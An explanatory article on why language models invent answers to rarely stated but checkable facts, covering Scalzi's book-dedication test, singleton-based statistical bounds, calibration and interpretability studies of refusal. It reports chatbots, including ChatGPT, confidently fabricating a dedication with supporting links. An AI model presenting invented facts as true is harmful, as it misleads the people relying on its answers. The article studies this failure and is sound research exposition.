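# Testing what language models know with rarely mentioned, easily checked facts

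## Obscure facts that anyone can check

Nearly all large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can name the capital of Norway. They do much worse on facts that people seldom write down, such as who a novel is dedicated to or the year a small museum opened, and they often make up a fluent, specific answer. Such facts are an easy way to test where a model's knowledge stops, because anyone can look up the right answer.

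In December 2025 the science-fiction novelist John Scalzi ran a small test of this sort by asking several chatbots who he had dedicated his novel *The Consuming Fire* to. He described the results on his blog, Whatever, in a post titled *"AI": A Dedicated Fact-Failing Machine*. No chatbot gave the right answer. The responses included a wrong name and refusals, and ChatGPT made up the wording of the dedication and attached two links as references.

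Scalzi's test shows that consumer products sometimes state false answers as fact even when the correct answer is in print, but it doesn't show how often. He made only a few tries on one book, and even a model that gets such a question right half the time would probably miss it at least once in that many tries. He then checked books by three other authors, but four authors are far too few to estimate a rate.

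The test also cannot separate a model from the product around it. Some of the chatbots used web search, as ChatGPT's two links suggest. An error in such an answer may come from a page the search found or from a misreading of it, in which case it is little evidence of what the model had stored.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the adjustable numbers (often many billions) that determine which text it produces. A developer sets them in two stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation more probable. The model keeps no copy of the documents to consult later. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers.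 This turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions and sometimes declines to.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), explains how both pretraining and post-training can make models worse at answering questions about rare facts. During pretraining, a fact's expected contribution to the model's updates is proportional to how often the fact appears. A dedication that appears on a handful of pages contributes to few updates, and later training on other material can overwrite them. Post-training may then lead the model to hedge or decline to answer obscure questions, even when it retains some trace of the answer.

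The "long tail" in the title of Badhe and colleagues' paper refers to the shape of the frequency curve, in which a small number of facts appear in text constantly and a vast number hardly at all. They note that researchers have no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. Their own definition is broad and includes rare entities, specialist knowledge and history with few digitised records.

To test what a model learned in training, researchers ask it questions closed-book, so it must answer from its parameters, without search or supplied documents. *Thomson* (2026) describes one such test, SimpleQA Verified, which has 1,000 short factual questions that often require knowledge of rarely mentioned facts.

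Even in a closed-book test, a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. A model may have a fact encoded in its parameters but fail to recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played but fail to answer which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

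A model's knowledge boundary separates the facts it can reliably give from those it cannot. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, define it by which questions the model can confidently answer. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) describes three nested boundaries. The outermost contains everything that people know and can express as a question and answer. The middle one contains the knowledge in the model's parameters, which at least one wording of the question could bring out. The innermost contains what the model gets right under every wording tested. A test with a few wordings can locate only the innermost boundary, and only roughly.

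### Wrong answers and refusals

A confabulation is a specific false answer presented as fact. An abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Neither gives the correct answer, but only a confabulation can mislead the person who asked.

Many researchers call the first of these hallucination, and use the word loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

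The word "confabulation" comes from clinical use, where it means a false account that fills a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues use it more narrowly than most, for errors that persist when the question is reworded or the sampling settings are changed, and on which the model never expresses uncertainty. If some variation produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. Their distinction is useful for diagnosis, but applying it takes about ten rewordings per question. In the broader sense, a single reply counts as confabulation if it is specific, confident and false.

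The grading instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) count an answer as a hallucination if it contradicts the reference answer or itself, or gets a concrete detail wrong, such as a name or a date. A vague wrong answer counts as incorrect but not as a hallucination. By that standard, a chatbot that replied "someone close to the author" would have failed Scalzi's question without hallucinating.

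The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. A model that gives seven wrong names and three refusals has a rate of 70%, however many other questions it got right. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, computed this rate for a large collection of models on obscure questions and found 98–99% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and 3–4% for the small versions of GPT-5. A gap that wide reflects differences in post-training more than in how many facts each model holds.

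### Popularity, exposure and checkability

A fact has three parts: an entity, an attribute and a value. In Scalzi's question the entity is the novel, the attribute is its dedicatee and the value is a name. Li uses the same scheme and adds the condition that nobody can derive the value from other facts. A dedicatee usually meets it, since nothing in a novel's plot or genre gives the name away. (Not always: plenty of authors dedicate books to a spouse, and a model could guess that.)

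People often confuse popularity, exposure and checkability. Popularity is how widely people know or mention an entity, and researchers often measure it by Wikipedia page views. A fact's exposure count is the number of training documents that state it, which researchers usually estimate by counting documents that mention both the entity and the value. A fact with an exposure count of exactly one is called a singleton. Checkability depends on whether someone can settle the question quickly using an authoritative source, regardless of what is in the training data.

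The three come apart in practice:

| Fact | Popular entity? | Often stated? | Easy to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The dedicatee of *The Consuming Fire* | Yes | No | Yes, in the book |
| The date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve | Yes | No | No, sources conflict |
| The sport of Charles Lebègue, an Olympian in 1900 | No | In almost every mention of him | Yes, in Olympic records |
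| The date of Lebègue's death | No | No | No, it is unknown |

*The Consuming Fire* is part of a bestselling series and the sequel to a Hugo Award finalist, according to its Tor Publishing Group page, but reviewers and booksellers have little reason to mention its dedication. The same is true of Chinua Achebe's essay collection *Hopes and Impediments*, which he dedicated to Michael Thelwell. People discussing that book tend to focus on its opening essay, an attack on Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness*.

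Lebègue is the opposite case, a Belgian shooter who came 19th out of 20 in the free pistol event in Paris. Few people have reason to write about him, and those who do are mostly compiling Olympic results, so they state his sport. Suppose a training set contained 20,000 documents about the novel, ten of which named the dedicatee, and 40 documents about Lebègue, 38 of which gave his sport. Lebègue's sport would appear in almost four times as many documents as the dedicatee's name, even though the novel was 500 times as popular.

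Even a book's dedication can be a frequently mentioned fact in texts about the person it names. Ezra Pound dedicated his first poetry collection, *A Lume Spento*, to William Brooke Smith, a painter who died in 1908. People write about Smith mainly because of his friendship with Pound, so a text about Smith is quite likely to mention the dedication.

A low-salience fact rarely appears in text but is easy to verify from an authoritative source, whether or not its subject is famous. Examples are who *The Consuming Fire* is dedicated to and the computer scientist Adam Kalai's birthday and dissertation title. Lebègue's death date does not qualify because nobody can check the answer.

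Decent evidence suggests that a fact's exposure matters separately from its subject's popularity. Li compared questions about the names of institutions and places with questions about their founding years, and grouped the entities by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. For the most obscure group, covered by one to five editions, average recognition across models was 0.30 for names and 0.26 for years. For entities covered by 16 or more, it was 0.73 for names but only 0.47 for years. Li's explanation is that thousands of documents repeat a famous bridge's name, but few of them also give its opening year. This seems roughly right, although the prominent group contains only 39 entities and Li presumed, rather than counted, how often each year is mentioned.

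The same pattern holds for people. In Li's sample of computer scientists, 69% of models recognised a researcher named Psaras, who has 318 citations but whose name appears alongside IPFS, a widely used file-sharing system. On average, 59% of models recognised a researcher with more than 10,000 citations. Li concludes that whether a model knows a fact depends on its "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that state the fact and attach it to the right name.

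*LMEnt* (2025) supports this more directly because it used searchable training text. It found that the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer tracked a model's performance better than page views did.

Popularity still has its own effects, and they are mixed. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled more about popular entities but a smaller share of its output was correct, while DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures. It is therefore an open but testable question whether models invent most on low-salience facts. A familiar name may also lead a model to invent facts, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found for false answers built on real associations.

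### Why checkable facts make good test items

If a model names the person a novel is dedicated to, readers can check the name against the dedication page without being experts on the author or on language models. That leaves them very little to argue about, whereas they may disagree about whether a model's summary of the novel is fair.

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) chose to study invented book and article references for much the same reason. They called these the "model organism" of hallucination research, like the fruit fly in biology, because such errors are frequent and easy to recognise.

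The best-known test built on this idea is SimpleQA, on which SimpleQA Verified is based. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They assembled 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that web sources support. A language model compares every reply with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the researchers checked 300 graded replies, they disagreed with the grader on two. Essays are much harder to grade for accuracy because each can contain dozens of claims.

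Even questions that are easy to mark need a reliable answer key. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 of the questions, and estimated from the mismatches that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Some questions were ambiguous or had more than one right answer. In others, reputable sources contradicted each other, which makes Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve a poor test item despite his fame. Book dedications have an advantage because the printed book is the authoritative source, though a later edition may have a different dedication.

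## Why facts seen only once lead to wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call a fact arbitrary if no pattern in the rest of the data predicts it, as with most book dedications. In their mathematical model, the right answer to each question is chosen at random from a set of possible answers, independently of the answers to other questions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* came out, 1977, which can't be worked out from a rule. By contrast, a model can learn from other examples how to tell that 572 is smaller than 120,523, even if nobody ever wrote that comparison down.

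OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai, the first author, and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and none of the three searched the web. The right answer is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT gave the right university but the wrong year, 2002, and the wrong title, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a made-up thesis at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave one at MIT in 2007. A title is a little less arbitrary than a birthday, since all three wrong titles were about learning or algorithms. But a researcher's field still allows a huge number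 of possible titles.

These are anecdotes, but the statistical account built around them uses a simple count of a model's training text to predict how often the model should make such errors.

### Estimating what the text left out

The count comes from Good–Turing estimation, a way to estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

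Suppose a training text contains ten sentences, each stating someone's birthday. Four are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other three are singletons, each about a different private individual. Since three of the ten sentences are singletons, the estimate is that 30% of further birthday sentences would be about people the text hasn't covered.

To see why this works, we can treat one of the ten sentences, chosen at random, as the last to arrive. If it is about Einstein, the other nine already give his birthday, but if it is about one of the private individuals, the other nine don't mention that person. The chosen sentence is therefore new in exactly three cases out of ten. *Forking* (2026) states the general result that the expected share of singletons in a sample equals the expected chance that a draw would be new to a sample with one fewer item.

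Ten sentences are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the estimate improves quickly as the sample grows. For a million independent statements, the error margin in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) works out to about 0.6 percentage points at 99% confidence.

The theory uses the share of sentences that are singletons, which is easy to confuse with the share of people who appear once. In the example, three of the five people (60%) appear once, but only 30% of the sentences are singletons.

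### From missing facts to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) connects this estimate to language models. It assumes an ideal training set in which every document is drawn independently, contains at most one arbitrary fact and has no errors. The model generates text without a question to answer.

Kalai and Vempala's result depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. To define calibration for a language model, they group statements by how likely the model is to produce them. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as of real text. Miscalibration is the total mismatch between these shares, on a scale from 0 to 1.

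Suppose that 30% of the statements in new text would be absent from the training set. A calibrated model must match that rate, so roughly 30% of the statements it generates will also be absent from the training set. The model can't distinguish the true statements among these from the false ones, and far more of the possible statements are false than true, so almost all of that 30% will be false.

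The formal result holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

The error rate here is the share of all the model's statements that are false. These papers call it the hallucination rate, but it differs from the rate defined earlier, which leaves out correct answers. The singleton share is the Good–Turing estimate, and n is the number of training documents. The term with 300 is negligible if possible false statements far outnumber true ones, as they do for most arbitrary facts. The last term mainly accounts for sampling error in the Good–Turing estimate and shrinks as the training set grows.

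The bound also assumes regularity, which in its simplest form means that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala's example of an arbitrary fact is what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where and why they ate it. If that person eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and will make fewer errors than the bound implies. Book dedications probably break the assumption somewhat, since the author's spouse is a better guess than a random name.

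Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to expect that even a training set the size of the web contains many facts that appear only once. Developers work hard to remove duplicate text, and in data that follow a power law, the fraction of entities that appear exactly once often stays constant as the dataset grows. Minutes of public meetings, for instance, are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats.

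### Judging whether an answer is valid

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can abstain, by comparing producing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Producing a valid answer is, in a precise sense, at least as hard as judging one, so a model that would fail at judging answers will also make errors when producing them.

The judging test is half valid answers and half wrong answers picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take it. The judge accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible wrong answers, and rejects it otherwise. For birthdays (ignoring leap years) there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

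error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Wrong dates together make up half of the test questions about a given person, so each one makes up only 1/728. The judge accepts a wrong date only if the model produces it more than 1/364 of the time, so the mistake is at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. The judge can also reject the right date when the model gives it very little probability. A calibrated model must then have put the missing probability on other unlikely answers, nearly all of them wrong.

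The term δ is a limited measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the answers above the threshold and their total probability in real text. Pretraining tends to make this difference small because, if the model's total were too high or too low, scaling all those answers' probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, which is what training optimizes for.

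For a birthday that the training text never states, the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* treats the true date as if it were picked at random after training, because the model has no information about it. Suppose the judge accepts 73 of the 365 dates, or 20%. It will reject the true date 80% of the time and accept a random wrong date 20% of the time, for an average misjudgement rate of 50%. Accepting more or fewer dates lowers one of these error rates and raises the other by the same amount, so the average stays at 50%. Twice 50% is 100%, so the model should be wrong nearly every time it answers a question about an unseen birthday.

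The share of answered questions that are unseen is roughly the singleton share, by Good–Turing. So if 20% of birthday statements appear only once, a base model (one that has been through pretraining only) should give a wrong date for at least about 20% of birthdays. The full bound for arbitrary facts, again with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ singleton share − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

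N is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm. With 364 wrong dates, the second term costs about half a percentage point. The third can cost a lot more. This is what the formula guarantees for a perfectly calibrated model if 20% of birthday statements are singletons:

| Birthday statements in training | Third term, in percentage points | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
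| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 19.3% |

The 20% figure is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections of facts. It is also an average that weights each person by how often the text mentions them, so Einstein counts for much more than someone with a single obituary. A model tested only on birthdays it had never seen would get nearly every answer wrong.

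Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is close to the best possible by constructing a calibrated model that nearly attains it. This model memorises every answer in the training text, abstains at the rate abstentions appear in the text, and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million birthday statements and 20% singletons, its error rate would be no more than 20.1%.

That model gets every singleton right. The theory uses singletons to estimate how much the text left out, and the unavoidable errors are on facts the text never stated. A real model may well get singletons wrong too, but those errors need a different explanation, such as limited memory.

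### Experiments with controlled repetition

Outsiders can't count the facts that appear only once in a commercial model's training text, so Miao and Kearns (2025) built their own datasets for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They drew 10,000 records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, and varied how unevenly the records repeated. On each dataset they trained a bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the item before it. Such a model produces false records by combining parts of different records. After a director's name, for example, it may pick a genre that followed the same name in another record.

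As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The direction matches the prediction, but the slope is half of what a one-for-one relationship would give. This is still consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the singletons. Miao and Kearns also found that the exact coefficients changed with the model and the data, so they treat the bound as a guide rather than an equation to fit.

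They then tested the calibration part by making some models overconfident. Counting 312 of the 5,000 training records (about 6%) one extra time halved the share of false records in some cases. The effect was strongest where singletons were common. Counting every record twice had no effect because it left the proportions unchanged.

The results were less consistent for transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies. In T5-small, with about 28% singletons in the data, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training reduced false statements by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. GPT-2 is more similar to current chatbots than T5-small is, so 8–10% is probably the better guide.

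Those reductions apply to text the models generated freely. Miao and Kearns separately measured errors when they gave a model a name and had it complete the person's birthday. In T5-small, this error rate stayed roughly level after the late repetition but kept falling slowly without it. Repetition seems to have made the model less likely to bring up facts it hadn't learned, but no better at supplying a fact on request, which is the ability that questions test.

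### Abstention in finished products

The bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to models that remain calibrated, and Kalai and Vempala write that nobody should take their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never confabulates by giving it a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. The bound does not apply to such a system because it is badly calibrated as an imitation of human text.

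Adding abstentions to the pretraining text would not be enough. A calibrated base model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in that text, and otherwise guesses when it has no information. The change has to come from post-training, which can move a model away from imitation. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, as the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

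OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. The gap Li found between GPT-4.1 and the small GPT-5 models suggests how much abstention can vary. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess largely because benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent wrong answers. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework the problem arises as soon as a model, calibrated or not, gives any probability to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them will be false, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for picking the true ones.

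The bounds depend on the ratio of unseen statements to true ones. If unseen statements outnumber true ones by a thousand to one, a model that makes statements beyond its training data will produce some falsehoods with at least 99.9% probability. There is also a 95% chance that at least 98% of those new statements are false.

Das and Srivastava's bound closes a gap in the earlier theory because it doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows, and eventually guarantees nothing, if one assumes only that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala could rule this out only by adding an assumption about how frequent each unseen statement is, which Das and Srivastava don't need.

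The version of their bound that predicts errors from the missing facts alone is weaker by a factor of K + 1, where K is the maximum number of true statements. In a world with a million facts, it guarantees only about a millionth of the original error rate, which is useless in practice. The version based on how much a model innovates is much more informative, but using it requires measuring the model's output.

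Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share of generated text that was new closely tracked the share the judges rejected. But this is only a modest test, because judging whether text reads like a review is very different from checking whether a birthday is correct.

### Invented references and limited memory

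Language models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, but singletons don't easily explain this. Authors publicise their work, so a typical title appears on a personal web page, in a CV, in publication indexes and in other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and Vempala therefore expected few singletons among references and concluded that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to make models invent them.

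This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate and allows errors from other causes. But a low singleton share doesn't imply that a model will be accurate, so the theorem can't be used to identify which facts a model will get right. Kalai and Vempala also inferred the low share from how academics behave, rather than by counting references in a training set. Titles may repeat often while details such as page numbers do not.

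Kalai and Vempala suggested that the cause was limited capacity, since even a model with far more parameters than there are articles has to use them for many other things. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) blamed poor models more generally in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. A database filled from the same training text would return the titles more reliably than a neural network does, so the text contained the information and the network represented it badly.

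A simple example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so its prediction would be the same if the sentence began with "He". If the two versions come up equally often, the model will get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however many times both appear in its training data.

Two other papers develop the idea of limited memory. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) proves a lower bound on error for a learner that must store random question–answer pairs in a fixed amount of space. The bound combines guessing on unseen questions with degraded recall of seen facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than a model's parameter count suggests, partly because structured knowledge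 takes up most of the room. If space is that limited, a model may do better to use it for facts that come up constantly. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites earlier work on compression to the same effect.

A model may wrongly answer a question about a book's dedication because its training text never named the dedicatee or because the model didn't retain the name. One wrong answer doesn't show which explanation is right, but they predict different results for a larger model trained on the same text. The larger model might retain a name that the text gave five times and a smaller model lost, but it would still have nothing to recall if the text never named the dedicatee.

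## Why a familiar name draws out an invented detail

A model that hasn't learned who a novel is dedicated to can still answer that it doesn't know. Some chatbots do this fairly readily when asked about unfamiliar people, but less readily for famous ones. Research on models' internal workings suggests that whether a model declines to answer depends partly on whether it recognises the subject, which it can do without having learned the detail in question.

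### How recognition switches off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they had it continue a sentence about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked in a chat format which sport he plays, it wrote that it was sorry but couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

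To find out what produced the apology, the researchers broke the model's internal activity down into features. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear when the text involves a particular concept, such as basketball or an unfamiliar name. They trained a more readable substitute network, with 30 million features, to imitate part of the model. They used this network to draw attribution graphs, which show how features strengthen or weaken each other in producing a particular word. Because the graphs describe the substitute, the researchers checked them by changing the same features in Claude and seeing what it wrote.

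In this model, researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat, because features that respond to the chat format switch them on. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball" instead of declining to answer.

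Changing the features had roughly the expected effects. When the researchers forced the known-entity features on during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport (chess, in one case). When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism can make a model confabulate. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. It declined without any suppression when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Batson has written papers too, so the main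 difference seems to be that the model recognised Karpathy's name.

These are a few hand-picked cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and switching on the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The features they found are probably only part of the mechanism.

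In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on different models, mainly Google's Gemma 2, and on many more subjects, which were basketball players, films, cities and songs. They used sparse autoencoders to find features. These are networks that describe a model's activity at any moment with a few features from a large set. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

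Some features responded almost exclusively to known subjects and others to unknown ones, and this held across all four types. For example, the best known-entity feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men*, and the best unknown-entity feature responded to the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers then steered the model, which means adding a feature's pattern to its activity while it runs. Boosting the unknown-entity feature in the smallest Gemma 2 model made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. The boost could even make the model refuse to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. When the researchers altered the model so it could no longer produce this pattern, refusals fell sharply.

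Boosting the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to make up a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. So the experiments are better evidence that unfamiliarity triggers refusals than that familiarity triggers invented details. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, and the same features affected refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have reused an existing signal of whether a subject is familiar. This would explain why refusals depend much more on the subject than on the attribute.

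Neither study tests that last step thoroughly. Ferrando and colleagues discarded subjects about which the model got exactly one attribute right, and didn't examine cases where a model knows a subject well but lacks one detail. The Karpathy example is closer to such a case, but it is a single question.

### Wrong answers that resemble recall

If a model recognises a subject and then guesses, the guess may draw on real information about that subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* separates these wrong answers, called associated confabulations, from unassociated ones, which have little to do with the subject. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace, which is an associated confabulation. If a model has no information about someone called Brenda Johnston, it may give an unassociated answer such as Portland, a plausible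 birthplace for anyone.

To tell them apart, the researchers blocked the route that information must take from the subject's name to the point where the model produces the answer. They then measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. They classed a wrong answer as associated if its change was larger than the average change for correct answers. This threshold is high, so the unassociated group probably includes some answers that depended on the subject, but less strongly.

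They had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences. It got 3,506 right, and of the wrong answers 1,406 were associated and 7,381 unassociated. The researchers also sorted the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views, and the lowest and highest groups looked very different:

| Popularity of subject | Correct | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
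| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Errors were about half as common for the most popular subjects as for the least popular, but associated errors were 14 times as common. Their share of all errors rose from about 1% for the least popular subjects to 29% for the most popular, which was still a minority.

Associated errors were much harder to detect. The researchers tried five methods, including classifiers that use the model's internal activity, and scored each by the chance that it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one. On this scale (AUROC), 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The methods scored 0.86–0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48–0.69 on associated ones. One method, based on the probability the model gave its answer, scored 0.49 on associated errors, so the model gave these errors about as much probability as its correct answers.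 Results for Mistral 7B were similar.

Part of this gap exists because the researchers identified associated errors by their resemblance to correct answers. But they did not directly use the answer's probability to sort the errors, and it also failed as a detector.

Associated errors were also harder to train away. The researchers trained one copy of Llama to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to another 1,000. It then refused 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated errors. A second copy, trained the same way on associated errors, refused only 33% of new prompts that had led to associated errors.

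The first copy also refused 28% of the prompts that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those the model had originally answered correctly. It had learned to refuse when it had no information to draw on, but it couldn't distinguish a false association from a true memory.

In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) found a similar gap between recognising a subject and getting the facts right in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. He asked four sizes of Bielik to say in one sentence who or what each subject was. The subjects were athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones in each category.

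A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could tell famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly at every size. Brzezinka then sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had another language model grade them. The number of athletes for whom all five were correct rose steeply with size:

| Model size (parameters) | Probe score, famous against invented | All five correct, strict grading | All five correct, lenient grading |
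|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The lenient grading is probably fairer, because the strict grading also penalised answers that a length limit had cut off. With either grading, the smallest model recognised famous athletes about as well as the largest but got far fewer of them right. The small models mostly identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

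Simple measures of the concentration of a model's activity separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, with scores of 0.97–1.00, so the signal wasn't just a reaction to odd-looking invented names. But neither these measures nor the probe reliably predicted which famous athletes the model would get wrong. The most promising result, a probe score of 0.93 in the largest model, was based on only nine athletes with wrong answers.

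Only two of Bielik's 2,520 answers about athletes were refusals, even though a third of the athletes didn't exist, so recognition can't have been what switched refusals off. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged them, but it doesn't fully explain the result. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Both model families carry a signal of familiarity, and the difference in behaviour most likely comes from post-training.

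### Invented and obscure subjects

If unfamiliarity triggers refusals, a model should refuse most often when the subject doesn't exist, and it might be more likely to invent details when the subject is real but obscure. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this with short questions about artworks and research papers. Half asked for details of real but little-known items, such as the dimensions of Abir Karmakar's painting *Surface 6* or the DOI (a permanent identifier) of a paper with six citations. The other half used the same wording to ask about items the researchers had made up.

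Models abstained more often on the invented items and made up answers more often about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training data, which makes models more likely to guess because a guess has some chance of being right. This fits the Karpathy case, where weakly active known-entity features were enough to produce an answer. Models may also abstain more on invented items because some of the titles sound wrong.

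It also matters whether a question assumes its subject exists. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They asked models either whether the thing exists or about one of its attributes, which assumes that it does. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it accepted the thing as real.

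Six widely used open models accepted an invented thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. The gap can be far larger in models that reason before answering. At its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B accepted under 5% of a sample of invented entities when asked if they existed, but 80% when asked about a place connected with them.

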